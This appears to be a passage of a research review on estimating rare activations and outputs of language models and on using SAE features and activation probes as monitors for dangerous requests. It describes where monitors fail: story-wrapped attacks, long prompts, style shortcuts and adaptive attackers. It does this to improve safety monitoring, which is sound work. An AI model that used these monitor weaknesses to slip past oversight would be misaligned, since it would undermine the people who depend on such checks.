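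Absence rules are especially useful for predicting missed texts, because a list of activating examples can't show what would have switched the feature off. Such rules seem to be common, although the paper's figures vary: over a quarter of features in the abstract, over a third of those with skip-gram rules in the introduction, and a majority in the results. Between 5% and 25% of texts that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained a word that weakened it. Adding up to four copies of such a word to the start of a text lowered the feature's value further with each copy.

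Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe a majority of features well, but the test was fairly easy. For each feature, the rules had to separate the 100 texts with the highest values from 100 random texts on which it was zero, so the test hardly covered weak activations or near misses. A feature also had to be active in at least 100 of 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens, which leaves out the rarest subjects. The method that found the most activating texts with the fewest rules used some training data to choose the rules. Choosing rules by weights alone gave higher precision but lower recall.

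The rules worked less well in later layers. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens, so a rule is a statement about words. In later layers, a rule refers to features that need rules of their own, and Friedman and colleagues' method leaves out the MLPs in between. *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added attention to attribution graphs by crediting it to pairs of features, but each graph still describes only one prompt.

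Even without the MLPs, the number of rules could grow quickly. If every feature needs 100 rules and each rule mentions two earlier features, describing a second-layer feature in terms of words could take 20,000 rules, and a third-layer feature 4 million. Many of these rules might overlap or hardly matter, so a shorter list could be nearly as accurate. But an approximate list can't rule out exceptions, and an exact list might be no easier to check than the model itself.

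## Can the frequency of rare activations be estimated before deployment?

If a feature activates often enough to show up in a test, counting its activations gives an estimate of their frequency. For rarer activations, a test gives only an upper limit, which holds only if users' requests resemble the test inputs. Researchers have developed methods to estimate the probability of events too rare to count and have applied them to what a model writes, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a feature of a trained language model.

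### What a test without activations shows

Suppose a feature stays inactive on all $n$ inputs in a test. If the inputs are independent draws from one source and the feature's true rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate that would make this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

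If none of one million test inputs activates the concept, the upper bound on the activation rate is about three in a million. The true rate could be zero, but the bound would still allow about 3,000 activations in a billion similar requests. Lowering the bound to one expected activation per billion requests would take about three billion test inputs without an activation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that outputs nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much.

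The bound also applies only to a single feature chosen before the test. If 1,000 features each activate on three inputs in a million, about 50 of them will stay inactive throughout a million-input test by chance. A bound that holds for all 1,000 features at once with 95% confidence is about ten in a million.

The derivation fails if users' requests come from a different source than the test inputs. Suppose one request in 10,000 after release is of a kind missing from the test, perhaps in another language, and the feature activates on half of those. A billion requests would then produce 50,000 activations, far more than the apparent limit of 3,000. A larger test from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. Repetition in the test also weakens the bound. A million inputs made from 1,000 templates may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent inputs, for which the bound is 0.3%.

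### Estimating events too rare to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the first formal statement of this problem for language models, although researchers had already studied it for image classifiers. Given a model $M$, a formally specified distribution of inputs $D$ and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the model's output, the task is to estimate

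$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

when this probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. With $n$ samples, an event much rarer than $1/n$ almost always gives a count of zero, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common. To correct for the change, it counts each input $x$ on which the event happens as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, where $p(x)$ is the input's probability under the original distribution.

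Suppose an output occurs only on prompts that contain a certain word, and on half of those. If one prompt in a million contains the word, the true probability of the output is 5 × 10⁻⁷. If half of the prompts sampled from $q$ contain the word, each of those prompts has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples should produce about 250 events, which gives an estimate of 250 × (2 × 10⁻⁶)/1,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷.

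Suppose a second, equally rare word has the same effect and $q$ doesn't favour it. The true probability doubles, but nearly every run of 1,000 samples will still give about 5 × 10⁻⁷. In about one run in 4,000, the second word will appear and trigger the event. That sample has a weight of 2, so the estimate will jump to about 0.002. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but a single run will almost always give an estimate that is too low.

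Activation extrapolation, the other family of methods, doesn't need an input that triggers the event. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, or to the scores (logits) it gives possible next tokens, and uses the fit to estimate the probability of values more extreme than any in the sample. Wu and Hilton's simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

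The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. For instance, suppose each part and remainder is a single number, and an event occurs when the two add up to more than 10. None of the samples (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 2) produces the event, but one of their nine combinations does, 6 with 5, so the estimate is 1/9. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If large values never occur together in real text, the estimate is too high.

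Wu and Hilton tested both families on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The methods had to estimate the probability that a particular token would get the highest logit. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

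Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving one well-chosen constant for every token. The version of importance sampling that could account for combinations of tokens did best on the larger models. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

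*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and so returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. At each stage of Parulekar and Liu's own method, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for the next stage. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

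This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on which errors matter most. QLD did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as someone worried about a catastrophe might. Both methods can also count activations that no real text produces.

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical reason not to abandon activation extrapolation. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling estimates the probability of that hash as zero. But the probability is easy to calculate if the hash is treated as random. A feature that activates only on a secret phrase might be similar, although treating the relevant computation as random would need to be justified.

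### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Wu and Hilton's models always choose the highest-scoring token, so each input either triggers the event or doesn't. Chat models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

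They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores,

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected elicitation probability by the same fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is three-quarters. The top two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts.

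| Number of queries | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2% |
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁰·⁵³, or 29% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from larger sets drawn from the same source. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

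| Quantity forecast | Line through highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance that at least one answer matches the target (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

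Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any query would produce such answers more than half the time. An answer can contain the keyword without being correct or usable, so this test was also only a rough measure of dangerous help.

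Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to about a thousand times as many queries as it started from, so the billion-query row in the example goes far beyond their tests. They also did not test what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries.

Ordinary rewording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate this probability for 309 requests and 25 rewordings of each. Some rewordings raised it by several orders of magnitude, although they were not attempts to get past safety training. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

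Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This was easier than forecasting for new subjects, because a random split can put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The test also left out four biosecurity requests because the model that wrote the rewordings refused them.

### From outputs to features

Wu and Hilton and Jones and colleagues all estimate outputs. Neither paper estimates how often a feature activates. That remains true of Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, who use a model's internal representations to decide which partly written answers to continue sampling, but still estimate the probability of an output. For a feature, the quantity to estimate would be

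$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,f_i(x) > \theta\,]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the highest value of feature $i$ on text $x$ and $\theta$ is the chosen threshold.

Estimating how often a feature activates is easier in one way than estimating how often a model produces a rare output. A feature's value on a given text is fixed, so one run of the model is enough, without repeated sampling to estimate an elicitation probability. The encoder's pre-ReLU value also varies while the feature is inactive, which shows how close each text came to activating it. A version of Jones and colleagues' method could fit a line to the highest of these values.

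Importance sampling would need a good supply of activating texts. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write texts that match a given direction in another model's activations. With eight texts per feature, it activated 89% of the SAE features held out of training. It never activated 6.5% of the features, so importance sampling based on its texts would estimate their frequency as zero.

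Estimating the frequency from activating texts also requires a weight for each text. The model that writes a text gives its probability under $q$, but nobody knows the probability that a real user will send exactly that text. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by drawing tokens independently, and suggested that future work use a separate generative model as the source of inputs. The estimate would then apply to that model's texts, which could differ from users' requests in ways that change how often the concept activates.

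Activation extrapolation avoids the weights but has to assume a shape for the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the extreme values. According to extreme value theory, as *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) summarises it, a tail can be exponential, heavy or bounded. Jones and colleagues assumed the exponential kind for their scores, and a feature's values need not follow it. Suppose a feature's value exceeds 2 on one text in 1,000 and 3 on one in 10,000, and the threshold is 7:

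| Assumed tail | How it continues | Activations in a billion texts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Ten times rarer for each extra unit | 10 |
| Heavy | Ten times rarer whenever the value grows by half | about 800 |
| Bounded, with a limit below 7 | Never reaches 7 | 0 |

All three fit the same two measurements. More data would help to tell them apart, but there is a further problem with using ordinary texts to forecast a feature for a rare subject. On texts about other things, its value may mostly reflect interference from other features. The tail of that interference doesn't reveal how many users will ask about the subject. If a share $s$ of requests concern the subject, the feature's rate is

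$$s \times \text{recall} + (1-s) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose one request in a million concerns a certain toxin, the feature's recall is 75%, and its false-positive rate is one in ten million. A billion requests would then produce about 750 correct activations and 100 false ones. Researchers can estimate recall from texts written for the purpose, but only for the styles they think to include. Rare-event methods are best suited to estimating the false-positive rate, because when the subject is rare, even a tiny rate can produce many false activations relative to correct ones. But the share $s$ of requests that concern the toxin depends on the users, and the best evidence about it comes from past requests or a trial release.

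A low forecast is not reassuring by itself either. If recall fell to zero, the 750 correct activations would disappear, but just as many people would still be asking about the toxin.

### The nearest attempts so far

The closest work on predicting threshold crossings comes from the Alignment Research Center. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a unit in a network exceeds a threshold, without running the network on any inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking averages, how pairs of units vary together, and some more complicated patterns that a bell curve can't describe.

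In one test, the networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the event was a final unit exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around two in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have found no events. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities fell to about two in 100 million.

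These networks had random weights and no attention, and their inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A language model's trained weights have structure that the method isn't designed to handle, and no formula describes the distribution of users' requests. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks and real datasets as open problems.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts how many features of an untrained SAE will never cross their threshold on a set of texts. The prediction depends mainly on how large the activations' average is compared with their spread. If the average is relatively large, it pushes some features so far below their threshold that no text in the set can activate them. The calculation assumes that the encoder's patterns point in random directions and that comparing the activations with them gives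 values that follow a bell curve. Because it only counts the dead features in a whole dictionary, it can't predict how often a particular feature will activate after training.

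## Do features recognise dangerous requests in unfamiliar text?

Features often recognise dangerous requests in unfamiliar text, but in most comparisons a probe trained on the model's raw activations recognises them better. Neither is accurate enough to work alone as a monitor, because dangerous requests are so rare that most alarms will be false.

A company can compute a feature's value on every request, but it can't know beforehand whether a detector built on one collection of texts will still work when users write in another language, use a code or hide a request in a long document. Features might plausibly do well here because an SAE learns them without labels, from a much wider range of text than a probe is trained on. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, including accidental differences in wording, while an SAE feature for dangerous pathogens might respond to them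 in whatever form they appear.

### Translations, images and examples

Some features generalise widely. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated on photographs of the bridge. Other features responded both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it, such as prose about software security flaws and code containing such a flaw. A feature for backdoors in code also activated on pictures of devices with hidden cameras.

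This breadth makes a feature more likely to activate on a dangerous request in an unexpected form, but also on a harmless discussion of the same subject. A high activation is therefore good evidence of a text's subject but much weaker evidence of its writer's intent.

Some features are less general. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The feature separated English sentences that contain the phrase "living room" from those that don't with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher value to a randomly chosen positive text than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was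 most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary report from October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether features make good detectors of prompts about biological weapons. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, giving some the raw activations from a model's middle layer and others the feature values computed from the same activations. A penalty pushed most of the feature classifiers' weights to zero, so that each relied on relatively few features. They trained the classifiers only on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic collections and one written by people.

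The best result for features came from a synthetic collection that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using raw activations. This means it ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 4 pairs out of 100, compared with 10 for the raw-activation classifier. The gap was smaller before translation. In one example, a student asked about the long-term effects of pneumonia, first in ordinary English and then in text-message shorthand. The feature classifier rated both versions harmless, but the raw-activation classifier rated only one of them harmless.

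In the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, however, raw activations did slightly better than features on the prompts written by people, which are probably the closest to what a monitor would face. Features had their clearest advantage on the most artificial test.

Three choices in the set-up made a large difference. One was whether the text had markers showing which parts came from the user and which from the assistant. Results were better when the model, the SAE and the classifier were all trained on text with the same markers.

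Another factor was how much biology the SAE's training data contained. Training the SAE on extra synthetic data about biology improved the feature classifier on every collection except the human-written one. We would expect a gain because subjects that are rare in an SAE's training data often get no feature of their own. The absence of a gain on human-written prompts suggests that the extra features may partly have captured the style of the synthetic data.

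A feature has a separate value on every token, but the classifier needs one number per feature for the whole prompt, so the remaining choice was how to combine these values. Suppose a feature for dangerous pathogens has the value 6 on a word in the middle of a prompt and 0 on the last token. Using only the last token gives 0, while taking the maximum over all tokens gives 6. With the maximum, features beat raw activations on every synthetic collection. On the human-written prompts, using the last token worked better than taking the maximum. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but pointed out that the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic data. For example, a document-formatting feature was more common in harmless training prompts, which led both kinds of classifier to label dangerous prompts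 as harmless.

A classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the features or on the full activations. The SAE's features therefore did not capture all the information about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues did not investigate further, but they suspected that the sparsity penalty shrinks every feature's value, leaving some of each feature in the unreconstructed part.

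The clearest benefit of features was that people could see how the classifier made its decisions. A decision tree classifies text through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One simplified tree used three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for ways of handling them. Trees built from features outperformed trees built from raw activations, though both were less accurate than the ordinary classifiers.

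### Harmful intent in requests to Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a much less favourable result. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected features to do best on unfamiliar text because they thought a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

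The researchers took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and turned some into harmless tasks that kept the alarming words, such as counting the words in the request. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples. The unfamiliar test had 3,850 examples from other collections, altered with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the researchers had held back from training.

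A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar text and 0.999 on unfamiliar text. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples that well. Classifiers using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar text but clearly worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

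The SAE itself seems to have discarded some of the relevant information, and the loss mattered mainly on unfamiliar text. Smith and colleagues trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or by 0.039 after the further training.

The test could show that features were worse than probes but not that they were better, because nothing can do noticeably better than 0.999. The probes also had some help from features. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests included questions. The researchers noticed this because one of the best features for telling dangerous and harmless requests apart responded to question marks. They removed such differences before the final comparison; otherwise, the probes would presumably have learned them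 and generalised less well.

### Results on 113 other tasks

A single task can suit one method by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on 113 tasks, from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a researcher with five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding classifiers built on SAE features. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, then tested it on separate data.

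With plenty of data, the feature classifiers performed best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They did not improve average performance when there were very few training examples (as few as two) or when one class was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better on average when up to half the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, including the one on living rooms.

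These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two explanations. Anthropic's collection may have been one of the few on which features do better than raw activations, or its raw-activation baseline may have been too weak. Bricken and colleagues summarised both the features and the raw activations by taking each number's maximum over all the tokens. This can work for features because each one has some meaning of its own, but the individual numbers in the raw activations usually don't. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), the maximums are (3, 3), which may represent something that neither token does.

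A better way to summarise raw activations is an attention probe, which learns which tokens to rely on:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The probe learns a direction $q$ that determines how much weight $a_t$ each token gets, and a direction $v$ that measures the concept. Changing the baseline had a large effect on the comparison:

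| Feature classifier | Baseline | Share of datasets on which features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention probe | 8.7% |

The counts behind these percentages are small. Kantamneni and colleagues mention 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Still, about half of the apparent advantage of reading the whole text disappeared once the baseline could read it too. The researchers also tried eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement with newer ones.

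### What the defeats show about features

Researchers disagree about how much these results count against SAEs. In a comment on the DeepMind work, Sam Marks argued that the experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He saw no strong reason to expect this improvement. He thought that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. A fairer test, in his view, would let someone choose which features the classifier may use, based on what they mean.

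Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the classifiers had lost in moving to unfamiliar text. The label of the living-room feature matched its task exactly, but the feature still failed in French.

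One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE may have failed to learn it.

Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of a harmful request might differ slightly from the one in the labels. Suppose the two agree on 98% of requests. A feature that followed the model's concept perfectly would get 2% of the labels wrong, while a probe trained on the labels could learn the human concept. The commenter suggested testing features on what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This is a good objection if the goal is to predict a model's behaviour, but it is less relevant to a company that wants to detect what its policy prohibits.

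Peng and colleagues favour SAEs for discovering concepts but not for detecting named ones. They suggest that SAEs do worse than probes at detection because an SAE's features contain less information than the activations they come from, while a probe can use everything in the activations. SAEs are more useful when someone wants to know what distinguishes two collections of requests and has no candidates in mind, because an SAE's dictionary provides thousands.

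The experiments on harmful requests support this division of labour, since Bricken and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both used features to find unexpected flaws in their data. But features may not be necessary even for finding such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to discover that the AI-written texts in a collection usually ended with a full stop, then found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe on a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most.

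### Probes trained on weapons requests

By 2025, Anthropic researchers were studying probes as a cheap way to detect requests about biological weapons. Having a separate language model read every prompt is expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe costs almost nothing because it uses activations the model has already computed.

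In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. The training set included translations, ciphers and jailbreaks. They tested the probes on about 4,000 dangerous questions, some altered in ways absent from the training set, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used successfully against other versions of Claude. The test also included harmless prompts, many of which looked dangerous.

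Their simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt, and did worse than even the smallest separate language model they tested. An average can hide a short dangerous passage in a long text. Their better version scores each token and keeps a running average that favours recent tokens:

$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the prompt's final score is the highest value $E_t$ reaches. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, all scoring 0.01 except five in a row that score 0.9. The plain average is 0.014, which looks harmless, but the running average rises to 0.87 by the fifth of those tokens. A single token with a score of 0.9 would raise it only to about 0.46, so the method also gives some protection against isolated mistakes.

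This probe performed about as well as a separate language model that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. Retraining a copy of the main model's final layer worked better, matching a separate model that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. Using either method to screen prompts first and pass suspicious ones to the strongest classifier cut compute more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy.

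Nobody tried to defeat these probes. The human testers had attacked different models and did not know that the probes existed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes depend on the model being attacked. They consider testing against such attacks necessary before anyone relies on the method.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked more broadly for conversations in which a model's answer could cause serious harm. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on synthetic conversations and tested them on other collections, including medical notes and real requests. The probes ranked conversations about as well as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters trained specially for the task, using roughly a millionth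 of the compute. Adding 32 examples of the kind of text they would monitor improved the probes further.

Their results also show that a probe can have a high AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, and still miss many high-stakes conversations at a strict threshold. The best probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the development collections. But when the researchers set a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless test conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%.

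### Probes that learn the wrong pattern

Other probes have missed most of the harmful requests in collections they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, for seven open models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. On unfamiliar collections, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points for harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points for harmful ones, and one probe flagged none of the harmful prompts in a standard collection.

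To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When a language model rephrased the same harmless content, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. Single words could also cause false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

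When asked directly whether each prompt was harmful, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on the collections where the probes had failed. So a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when a probe on its activations has learned something other than harmfulness.

The training data probably explain much of the difference between this result and the AUROC of 0.999 that Smith and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 prompts from each collection, with no jailbreaks or harmless lookalikes, and didn't remove differences in style between the collections. Their probes could do well in training by recognising the style of one collection, just as Smith and colleagues' probes might have done by recognising question marks.

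The two groups also used different measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose harmful prompts score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1 in training, so someone sets the threshold at 0.5. In a new collection, the harmful prompts score 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.05. The AUROC is 1 because every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, but the probe flags nothing. Wang and colleagues did not report whether harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. Someone could lower the threshold using labelled examples of the new kind of text, but a new kind of request usually reaches a monitor before anyone has labelled it.

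### Probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes the research behind them. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate requests from people who defend computer systems. Security experts therefore wrote or labelled both attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them.

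Very long prompts were the hardest case. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attack may occupy a few dozen of them. Training probes on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The probe they selected computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, as an attention probe would, and takes the highest of these averages. They compared it with a plain averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt.

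| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
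| Missed attacks in known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks disguised by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt. Taking the maximum over single tokens can instead cause false alarms, because each extra token is another chance for a mistake. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. A hypothetical detector that makes a mistake on one token in 500,000 would wrongly flag only about 0.2% of prompts with 1,000 tokens, but about 83% of prompts with 900,000. The same problem arises when taking a feature's maximum over a whole text, so a false-positive rate measured on short texts doesn't carry over to long ones.

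Kramár and colleagues combined all the errors into one score that gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. A variant of the probe scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they describe it as better than every language model they tested. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error overlap.

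A language model produced the disguised attacks in the table by rewriting each request as part of a story, and the selected probe missed more than two-fifths of them. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their work is the best-documented case of a company using a model's activations to detect dangerous requests in practice, but it concerns probes trained for a single subject, not features from a dictionary.

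### Rare requests and false alarms

If a share $s$ of requests are dangerous, and a detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, its precision (the share of its alarms that are true) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + (1-s)\,f}$$

Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, the recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The detector correctly flags 80 dangerous requests and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are true. Published error rates give lower figures still, if we assume the same 100 dangerous requests in a million:

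| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short requests | 91% | 0.3% | 91 | 3,000 | 3% |
| Selected probe for Gemini, short requests | 91% | 0.7% | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |
| Best probe of McKenzie and colleagues | 43% | 1% | 43 | 10,000 | 0.4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows the real share of dangerous requests, and it surely differs between services. If that share were ten times higher, the precision in the top row would be 44%.

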